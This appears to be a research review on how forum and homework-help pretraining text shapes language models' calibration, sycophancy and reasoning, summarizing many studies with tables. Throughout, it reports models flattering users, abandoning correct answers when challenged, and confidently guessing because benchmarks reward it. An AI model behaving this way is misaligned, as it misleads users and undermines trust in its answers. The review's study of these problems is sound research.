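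Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models keeps this problem going. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

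"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because answering earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. A model that is 80% sure should write "I don't know", because answering would lose an average of 1 point.

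The researchers argue this from incentives and didn't test it by training models under the two scoring systems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same point and predicts that ordinary training will keep harming calibration until developers measure it. Post-training can also target calibration directly. For example, *CALIBER* (2026) rewards models for stating a confidence that matches how often they are right.

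An assistant's expressions of certainty can still carry some information about whether its answers are right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer MMLU questions with an epistemic marker in each answer. GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong in an ordinary test, but only 11% of its strongly worded English answers were wrong. In Mandarin, 18% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's markers were nearly useless. Across five languages, 49% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, and it was about as accurate when it expressed doubt.

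### Training text that marks its own doubts

A model could learn to hedge usefully if the doubts in its training text matched real gaps in knowledge. *It's All Training* provides some evidence for this. Language models wrote its SYNTH corpus from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The corpus includes worked reasoning with special symbols for certain and uncertain steps, and about 20% of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge instead of a confident answer.

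The researchers asked four models trained on SYNTH what they knew about 500 subjects from those articles. They split each answer into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Then they compared answers whose reasoning contained mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose reasoning contained mostly "uncertain" ones:

| Model size | Facts supported, mostly certain | Facts supported, mostly uncertain |
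|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
| About 320 million | 35% | 25% |
| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

The symbols carried information about accuracy in the three larger models but not in the smallest. The researchers tested no sizes between 56 million and about 320 million parameters, so this ability could emerge anywhere in that range. When uncertain symbols dominated, the three larger models stated 15 to 20% fewer facts. The smallest also stated slightly fewer, 10.6 instead of 11.7, but those facts were no more or less accurate.

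The largest model also declined to answer for about 67% of a further 600 subjects that weren't in the source articles, compared with 20% of those that were. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined for only 7% of the new subjects. Its willingness to answer was partly justified, because it had probably read about many of them and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

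The study has no comparison model trained on the same text without the symbols, so it can't show how much the symbols contributed. When the researchers retrained the 600-million-parameter model without any of the worked reasoning, which also removed the symbols, its TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points.

Models may learn a much looser connection between doubt and knowledge from ordinary training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace models' stated confidence back to their training data. For each question, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled talk about confidence. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how the model would change if trained on that text with how it would change if trained on its own answer and stated confidence.

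For every 100 comparisons in which texts about confidence had more influence on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, there were 78 in which texts about the subject had more. For the 7-billion-parameter version, there were 142. Xia and colleagues conclude that the larger model may be copying the language of confidence without learning when it is justified. They estimated influence without retraining the models, and they acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly.

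None of these studies trained models on versions of real forum answers edited to sound more or less confident, then measured the models' calibration. So they provide no direct evidence that confident wrong answers from the public make models overconfident.

Any effect on wording would probably depend on how the writers' certainty relates to their accuracy. Suppose a forum has 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and "I'm sure" appears in 10% of each. Then 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones contain the phrase, so answers with "I'm sure" are right 70% of the time, the same as answers without it. If the phrase instead appears in 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 70 right answers and 90 wrong ones contain it, and answers with "I'm sure" are right only 44% of the time. A model that copied the second pattern would be right less often when it sounded certain. The homework thread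 fits the second pattern, but the Stack Exchange counts can't show how typical it is.

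## Does forum text teach models to agree with the user?

If forum text makes models sycophantic, base models should tend to agree with users before any post-training. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models agreed with opinions users had stated, and that training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found that they agreed with users little or not at all, although later instruction-tuned models clearly did. Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed to preference training, because they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which assistant reply people preferred.

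Yao and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from using one word for two behaviors. Deference is following a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Capitulation is abandoning an earlier answer when the user objects.

### How far a claim moves a model

They tested 13 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. The checkpoints came from five families with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there were four base models. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence that named one of the options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option and calculated:

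gap = ln(P(model's own answer) / P(named option))

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The gap measures how much more likely the model is to give its own answer than the named option, and the push measures how much of that gap the claim removes. A flip occurs when the named option becomes the model's most likely answer.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and option B 15%. The gap between them, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 4, or 1.39. When a user suggests B, the probabilities change to 30% and 60%. The gap is now −0.69, a shift of 2.08, and the model's answer changes to B. A post-trained model might start at 96% and 1%, a gap of 4.56. The same shift would leave a gap of 2.48, for example with probabilities of 84% and 7%, and the answer would stay the same. The suggestion shifted both models equally, but counting only changed answers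 would make the second look less sycophantic.

Real models differed in much the same way. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second by a factor of 2 to 20, usually with only a small gain in accuracy. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often in response to a claim in the prompt, even though the claims pushed them toward a different answer at least as strongly.

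Merely mentioning an option had a surprisingly large effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it raised the log-odds of B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the base models, a claim from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as this mention. A professor's claim, or the user's own opinion, raised the log-odds by about one unit more, which multiplies the odds of the named option by about 2.7.

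Post-training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked them on four sets of questions in each family. The base model and the released model trained from it ranked the two sources in the same order in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training did raise the influence of the professor and the user in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to between two and four units above that of a bare mention, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family. Models moved further for a user who insisted than for one who thought the answer "might be" B, but a professor who insisted had less effect than one who simply gave the answer.

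Deference therefore begins in pretraining. This fits the earlier experiments, where models learned from their training text which sources to trust. Forum posts could contribute to deference, but so could news articles, textbooks and any other text that quotes experts, and these results don't separate their effects.

### "Are you sure?"

The pattern was different for capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. The user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and names no alternative. Yao and colleagues could measure this in only three of the four base models, because OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. The base models abandoned at most 20% of correct answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest one.

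Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning produced the highest rate of abandoned answers and preference training then lowered it, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

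Models changed their correct answers much more often when the user named an alternative. When "I think the answer is B" appeared in the same prompt as the question, it flipped 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers. When the user said it after the model had answered, it flipped 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest, fewer than its base model did. So post-training can also make a model less likely to give up a correct answer when a user disagrees.

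However, Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when merely challenged.

### A test in which every base model gave way

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' result on capitulation. They tested three open model families at each major stage of training, using three benchmarks. In SycEval, a user rebuts the model's answer to a math or medical question, and the score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In a test based on Perez and colleagues' questions, the user describes a background and an opinion before asking for the model's view. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about 50% of the time. The third benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures indulgence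 toward people who ask for personal advice. These are the scores, in percent, where higher means more sycophantic:

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval (rebuttals) | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval (rebuttals) | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
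| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez (opinions) | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's biggest increase on opinions after the base model came from a final stage of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than preference training, establish most of the sycophancy. They acknowledge that preferences may have shaped the fine-tuning data indirectly, because other companies' preference-trained models generated much of it.

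The base models scored 59% to 78% on SycEval and 20% or less on Yao and colleagues' test, but the two tests put different pressure on the model. Every SycEval rebuttal of a correct answer proposes a wrong answer, and some add a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or a fake research paper. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative after the model had answered, the Llama 3.1 base model changed its answer on about half of the questions. Yang and colleagues got a similar 59% for the same model, which they tested as the base of Tülu 3.

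Half of the SycEval rebuttals came before the question, in a fresh prompt, so they measured deference. For the other half, the base models' prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change. The prompts for models with a chat format had no such label.

The overall scores also combine opposite trends in math and medicine. In all three families, the rate after supervised fine-tuning was 27 to 30 points lower than the base model's on math, but 3 to 20 points higher on medicine. Some of the base models' changed math answers may have been ordinary mistakes on a second attempt. Yang and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a neutral user message, so readers can't tell from the scores which changes were such mistakes and which were yielding to the user.

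The opinion test has another problem with base models. In one question, a man named Mark introduces himself as a language researcher, gives his view of research on how models work, and asks whether the model agrees with a claim about that research. A base model has no settled role as an assistant, so it may pick Mark's opinion because it is predicting what Mark would answer rather than flattering him.

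### Yielding before and during mid-training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did include a neutral message. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages, where a lineage is one path from a base model to a released model. Each test began with a short moral account, such as one by a narrator who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict, which was "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without giving a reason, or sent the neutral message, which said that they had been looking at the question again that evening. The model then gave a second verdict.

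At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Huang and Cai therefore define capitulation as the rate of abandonment under pressure minus the rate after the neutral remark. For opposing opinions, this score was 0.24 at that checkpoint, so the model abandoned its verdict about 70% of the time when faced with them, but mostly for reasons other than pressure.

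Within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, the score rose to 0.59. A model can't abandon more than 100% of its verdicts, so the neutral rate must have fallen to 41% or less. Part of the rise therefore came from the model getting better at keeping a verdict when nobody opposed it. Deference within the conversation, which the researchers calculated without the neutral remark, also rose over the same period, so this improvement can't explain the whole rise. Capitulation to bare challenges increased about 2,000 steps later. Deference to an opinion in a single prompt hardly changed.

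Mid-training had introduced this 100-billion-token mix:

| Material | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages, mostly high-scoring | 27.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Synthetic math | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 |

The questions and answers include the 5.9 billion tokens that GPT-4o-mini wrote from Reddit posts and comments. The web pages probably also include ordinary forum threads. The instructions include 1.1 billion tokens based on Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which produced the checkpoint that capitulated most in Yao and colleagues' Tülu 3 family.

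This makes the instructions a more plausible cause than the Reddit questions. A multiple-choice question made from one comment doesn't show a user objecting or an assistant backing down. But nobody has repeated this mid-training leaving out one or the other, and the rest of the mix changed at the same time. Huang and Cai state that they did not isolate a cause. They also saw the rise only when they marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early mid-training checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the chat format.

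Two other lineages are evidence against a simple rule that instruction data causes capitulation. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first measured pretraining checkpoint, and showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus v1 8B had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, yet its score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, post-training typically raised or lowered the score by 0.11.

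Huang and Cai found capitulation in most base models, while Yao and colleagues found little. The planted verdicts may account for some of the difference. Yao and colleagues challenged only correct answers that the model had chosen itself. The verdicts Huang and Cai planted were often ones the model might never have given, so an objection could simply return it to the answer it would have chosen. Huang and Cai's questions also had only two possible verdicts, so even "Are you sure?" pointed to the other one. Base models in Yao and colleagues' tests were likewise less steadfast on a set of two-option questions.

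### Which questions a model gives way on

A model's score can vary widely between questions, which its average doesn't show. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In the story about the peanut cookies, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the Meta assistant's chance only from 49% to 60%.

Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint could predict the questions on which a released model would yield most to pressure. After accounting for the checkpoint's behavior without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error its response to pressure removed. A base model's response removed a median of only 3%. The response of the checkpoint from the released model's own preference training removed most of the error, 85% to 98% in the main comparison on moral questions.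 That of a model trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%.

If pretraining on forums taught a model to give way on particular questions, the base model's responses to pressure should have been more informative than they were. Forum text could still have an indirect effect. In three post-training routes that Huang and Cai examined closely, the pretraining checkpoints' behavior without pressure could explain up to 30% to 45% of the variation in how much the released model yielded. Pretraining text affects which answers a model is unsure of, and those answers are easier to change. A forum full of conflicting explanations of the seasons might therefore make a model easier to sway on that subject without teaching it to please users.

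### Looking for sycophancy in the training text

Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) traced "persona directions", patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as sycophancy, through the pretraining of the language models OLMo 3 and Apertus. According to Huang and Cai's summary, directions taken from early checkpoints could still change the behavior of post-trained models. Yao and colleagues write that the sycophancy direction appears very early in pretraining, while Yang and colleagues write that the directions are largely formed and stable by early mid-training. A model that can represent sycophancy doesn't necessarily behave sycophantically, since it would need some such representation to predict flattering characters in fiction.

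Yang and colleagues used a similar direction to score training text. Their direction was the average difference between a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user's stated opinion and when it disagreed. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activity raised its rated sycophancy from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, so the direction had some connection with the behavior. In OLMo 3, the rating rose only from 27.2 to 28.0.

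They then measured how strongly different texts activated the direction, with the average for each family's training data set to zero. Human replies from Reddit averaged between −0.165 and −0.114 in the three families, while the fine-tuning and preference data all averaged above zero. When Reddit users clearly preferred one of two replies, the preferred reply scored higher only about 52% of the time. The multiple-choice questions made from Reddit scored lowest of the 54 datasets in OLMo 3's training.

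Reddit's low scores may not mean that its text is free of sycophancy, because the method also responds to style. Yang and colleagues warn that human writing may score lower for that reason alone. The top-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of math word problems about characters such as a skeptical beef farmer, which don't seem sycophantic. The researchers noticed that high-scoring texts often contain names and cheerful words. The comparison between two Reddit replies is fairer because people wrote both, and it suggests that Reddit votes favor agreeable replies only slightly, if at all.

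### What forum users tell the person asking

People on forums often contradict the person who asked. In the invented homework thread, the second person to reply contradicts another answerer, and would probably have corrected the student in the same way if the student had proposed the distance theory in the question. Some forums exist largely for this purpose, such as the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

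ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues developed, includes 2,000 posts from this subreddit for which the community's verdict was "You're the Asshole". Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the models' replies and the human replies released with the benchmark. It judged whether each reply validated the poster's feelings, avoided direct guidance, or accepted the poster's framing of the situation. These are the human baseline and the ranges for the three model families:

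| Replies | Validated the poster | Avoided direct guidance | Accepted the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.7% | 4.2% | 64.6% |
| Base models, all replies | 5–10% | 4–8% | 82–90% |
| Base models, coherent replies only | 14–20% | 7–12% | 89–96% |
| Final models | 52–82% | 70–87% | 74–92% |

The final models were far more indulgent than the crowd. The base models were much closer to the crowd on validation and directness, but their figures are less certain because most of their replies were incoherent or unresponsive. Supervised fine-tuning greatly increased scores on both measures in every model family.

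The benchmark exaggerates the gap by including only posts where the community had already judged the poster to be at fault. But the gap is still large on its 3,027 open-ended advice questions, which don't depend on such a verdict. On those questions, 19.3% of the human replies validated the asker, compared with 61% to 89% of the final models' replies.

The base models already accepted the user's framing much more often than people did. Forum text might partly explain this, since most answers on question-and-answer sites accept the question as written. Advice columns, FAQs and textbook exercises do the same.

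### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they removed forum text from a pretraining corpus, retrained the model and measured sycophancy. Longpre and colleagues trained a model without the Pile's social text that could have been used for this test, but their published comparison covers other abilities. The case against forums as a main cause is therefore indirect. It is that base models hold their positions in some tests, forum users are blunt, and indulgence rises sharply during fine-tuning. Forums are harder to rule out as a cause of deference, because base models already show it and nobody has traced it to a particular kind of text.

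Wettig and colleagues' format labels would make the experiment feasible. Researchers could train one base model on the original data and another on data with comment sections and Q&A forums replaced by other pages on the same topics, then give both the same post-training. They would need to measure deference and capitulation separately, at equal firmness and with a neutral message for comparison. Otherwise, a model that had only become less sure of its answers might look more sycophantic.

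Even then, removing only part of the forum text might have no visible effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models on random samples of different sizes from part of OLMo 3's preference data. Larger samples produced more sycophancy, but about 75,000 examples, less than 30% of the whole preference set, were enough to match the model trained on all of it. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data and that simple filtering won't easily remove it. If the same is true of pretraining text, a filter that halves the amount of forum text could leave sycophancy unchanged even if forums were one of its causes.

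## Does forum and homework-help text help or harm reasoning?

A worked solution can teach a model a method as well as a fact. To find the slope of the line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), a student subtracts the heights to get 6, subtracts the horizontal positions to get 2, and divides to get 3. The same method works for any two points unless one is directly above the other. Written steps also make each prediction easier. A model that has read "6 / 2 =" only has to divide, while a model that has read only the question has to do all three calculations before it can predict the answer.

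Models can learn procedures from text that contains no facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models learned more from language, code and mathematics when they were first trained on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of sequences improve particular skills. So a factually unreliable forum post could still help a model learn to work through a problem.

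### Tracing sums back to web pages

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that had most affected particular answers. The exact test would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which would take far too much computation. They estimated the result instead:

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

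L(x) is the model's loss on document x, and f is the log-probability it assigns to its own answer. The gradient, ∇, measures how a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would shift if x counted for slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

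The study applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents drawn from the pretraining corpus in its usual proportions. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered slopes for both models, plus two-step arithmetic for the smaller and linear equations for the larger.

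| Measure | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The sample did contain some of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the results of individual steps in documents outside the top 500. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. The models therefore seemed to draw on pages that showed the method rather than pages that stated the result.

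Stack Exchange supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents for reasoning as expected from its share of the corpus. Other sources of code supplied about twice their share.

However, Ruis and colleagues saw similar patterns at the bottom of the ranking, among documents that made the models' answers less likely. They chose types of question that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so these documents mostly made correct answers less likely. Some may contain mistakes, while others may just use a different method or notation. The tenfold figure shows that Stack Exchange matters for this kind of reasoning, but not that its overall effect is good.

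The study covers only simple mathematics and a small sample of the corpus, and it does not account for fine-tuning. The scores are also estimates, although one retraining check supported them. In that check, accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the most influential documents from a set of fine-tuning data than when they removed the same number at random.

### Training without Stack Exchange

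Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, retrained models to measure what each source contributes. They trained small models from scratch on seven sources, and then left out one source at a time. The sources were Stack Exchange, FineWeb-Edu, Wikipedia, research papers, OpenWebMath, program code and mathematical code. The models saw equal amounts of each source and no repeated text, so FineWeb-Edu's much greater size gave it no advantage. The researchers measured each source's contribution on separate sets of code, mathematics and general knowledge:

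contribution = loss without the source − loss with it

A positive number means that the source helped. Removing FineWeb-Edu did the most damage in all three areas, so removing Stack Exchange did less in each. The paper shows the Stack Exchange results only as curves on a graph, without giving numbers, and doesn't discuss them. It says that program code helped with mathematics as well as coding, and that Wikipedia contributed little to either.

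The test sets complicate the comparison. Zhao and colleagues built them only from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored above 4, then had a language model pick the best examples. This may favor models trained on FineWeb-Edu, since the same classifier selected the pages in that corpus. The code test also included text from Stack Exchange, so a model trained without Stack Exchange would probably do worse on it even if it could code just as well.

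Their final recipe had two pretraining phases of 2 trillion tokens each. From the first phase to the second, Stack Exchange's share fell from 5.0% to 0.9% and FineWeb-Edu's fell from 63.8% to 54.8%, while OpenWebMath's rose from 6.9% to 23.3%. Because OpenWebMath includes many pages from Stack Exchange and other help sites, forum mathematics may still have become more common overall. OpenWebMath has only 12.6 billion tokens, so the models were trained on each page, including those with wrong solutions, about 48 times on average.

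Both the tracing study and this one measure how well a model predicts text. A source can look more or less useful on another measure, as Q&A forums did in Wettig and colleagues' mixes for MMLU and HellaSwag.

### Checking, backtracking and wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

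The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, which means checking a result
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, which means splitting a problem into parts
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama did. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Llama models fine-tuned on blank reasoning, or on placeholder tokens of the same length, reached only 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone weren't enough.

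The researchers then fine-tuned Llama only on solutions that displayed the habits but were wrong, and it improved just as much. They conclude that the habits matter more than correct answers.

This conclusion may not apply to wrong answers in general. Reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers, so it could correct whatever the model had learned from the wrong solutions. A failed Countdown attempt can also consist entirely of true statements, such as "30 + 3 = 33, and 33 − 4 = 29, which is too low." Most wrong homework solutions, however, have at least one false line.

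Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether models could learn the habits from web text. They had a language model examine 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that barely did. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, keeping each document's habits or lack of them.

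Further training on the first set, followed by reinforcement learning, brought Llama to about Qwen's level. The second set produced little improvement. Each set was about 0.07% the size of OpenWebMath, so a small amount of suitable text had a large effect, at least on this game. Some of the habits may have come from the Qwen model that rewrote the text, although it rewrote the second set too.

### Do quality filters keep false starts?

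Someone solving a problem on a forum might write, "Wait, that gives 9, which is too big. I dropped a minus sign, so let me redo it." Nobody appears to have measured how often quality filters keep passages like this, but earlier audits offer some clues.

FineWeb-Edu's criteria give higher scores to coherent, textbook-like material, and textbooks normally show only the attempt that worked. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier gave lower scores to first-person writing. Both filters may therefore favor solutions without visible mistakes. DCLM's classifier is harder to predict because its Reddit examples are conversational but also finished explanations, which may contain few abandoned attempts.

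Rewriting could remove more false starts than filtering does. A language model that cleans up a messy solution will probably delete the failed attempt along with the small talk. This may have happened when Ettinger and colleagues had part of FineMath rewritten. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this by asking for the thoughts as well as the answer.

Filters are probably not the only reason these habits are rare. People usually work out a problem before they post the solution, and they have little reason to write up their failed attempts.

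### When should a model see worked reasoning?

Some developers now add worked problems to pretraining instead of saving them for later. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, code and mathematics. For the other three, reasoning problems with answers made up 20% of the training text. These came from a large, diverse set of 336 billion tokens, from a small set of 1.2 million detailed solutions by strong models, or from both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. These are their average scores:

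| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning, on harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% |

Doubling the fine-tuning data for the first model raised its score only to 34.0%, still below the other three models. After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the model pretrained on neither. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, and that diversity matters most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning.

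In the comparison of diversity and quality, the model trained on the small set could have scored lower because of repetition as much as a lack of variety. If the small set filled 20% of a trillion tokens, each of its 1.2 million examples had to supply about 167,000 tokens on average. No worked solution is that long, so the model must have seen the same examples many times.

The study's warning about "mixed-quality" data is mainly about short or shallow reasoning, not incorrect answers. When the researchers took the model pretrained on the large set and fine-tuned it on that set again, it averaged 28.4% on mathematics tests. Using only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens raised the average to 61.0%, while doubling the amount of unselected data lowered it to 23.5%. The researchers selected these examples by length and didn't sort them by whether the answers were right.

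Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, asked how much of a fixed budget should go to worked reasoning and how much to single facts. They built an artificial world in which each fact links one entity to another through a relation, and a worked example follows several of these links in a row. Every fact appeared on its own, but some never appeared in a worked example. A mixture of single facts and worked examples generally did better than either alone.

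For a simplified model, the researchers derived the best weight for single facts in training, leaving out an error that shrinks as the world grows:

weight = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

Here L is the number of steps in a worked example, and q is the fraction of facts that never appear in one. With two steps and half the facts missing, z is 1 and the best weight is 50%. With four steps, z is 2 and the weight rises to 58%. Longer reasoning therefore requires relatively more practice with single facts. The researchers attribute this to long examples using up more of the budget, which makes it more important to cover the facts some other way.

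They then trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of real text. It combined FineMath's general web pages with MathLake, a collection of worked mathematics problems, in different proportions. These are the losses on solutions to GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, where lower is better:

| Share from MathLake | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
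| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

General mathematical web text was clearly useful, but it worked better with a modest share of worked problems. The collapse at 100% worked problems probably comes from repetition, because the MathLake sample had only 277 million tokens and that model saw each problem about 36 times.

In another experiment, they kept MathLake at 20% of all training tokens but varied when it first appeared. The loss was 1.744 when it was there from the start, 1.771 when it first appeared after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps, and 2.411 when it first appeared after 8,000. Delaying MathLake also concentrated it into fewer steps, and with the longest delay the model trained on nothing else for the last 2,000 steps. The small increase in loss from the 4,000-step delay is therefore a better guide to the effect of timing alone.

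Akter's and Huang's teams both favor introducing reasoning data early. Akter's team compared pretraining with and without such data, while Huang's team varied when it appeared during pretraining. Huang's team didn't vary the quality of the data or test what happens after fine-tuning. The Countdown experiment weakens the case that a late start does lasting damage, because training on 8.3 million tokens after pretraining was enough to change how Llama learned. But catching up on a single game may be much easier than catching up on a broad set of exams.

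### Wrong answers, wrong steps and missing steps

Homework answers can go wrong in ways that should affect a model differently. Suppose a student asks how to solve 3(x + 2) = 21, for which the correct answer is x = 5. Three people reply:

- "3x + 6 = 21, so 3x = 15, so x = 4."
- "3x + 2 = 21, so 3x = 19, so x = 19/3."
- "x = 5."

The person who got 4 made a mistake only in the last division. The solution would still give a model trained on it a correct example of expanding the brackets and isolating x. The Countdown result is most reassuring about cases like this, where the approach is useful but the final answer is wrong.

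The person who got 19/3 forgot to multiply the 2 by 3. This mistake is more worrying because many students make it in the same way. Krestnikov's experiments, which come closest to varying the share of wrong solutions in pretraining, suggest that a shared false rule does more harm than scattered slips, at least when it affects more than one step. Gandhi and colleagues didn't vary the share of wrong solutions, and neither Akter and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues inserted wrong steps.

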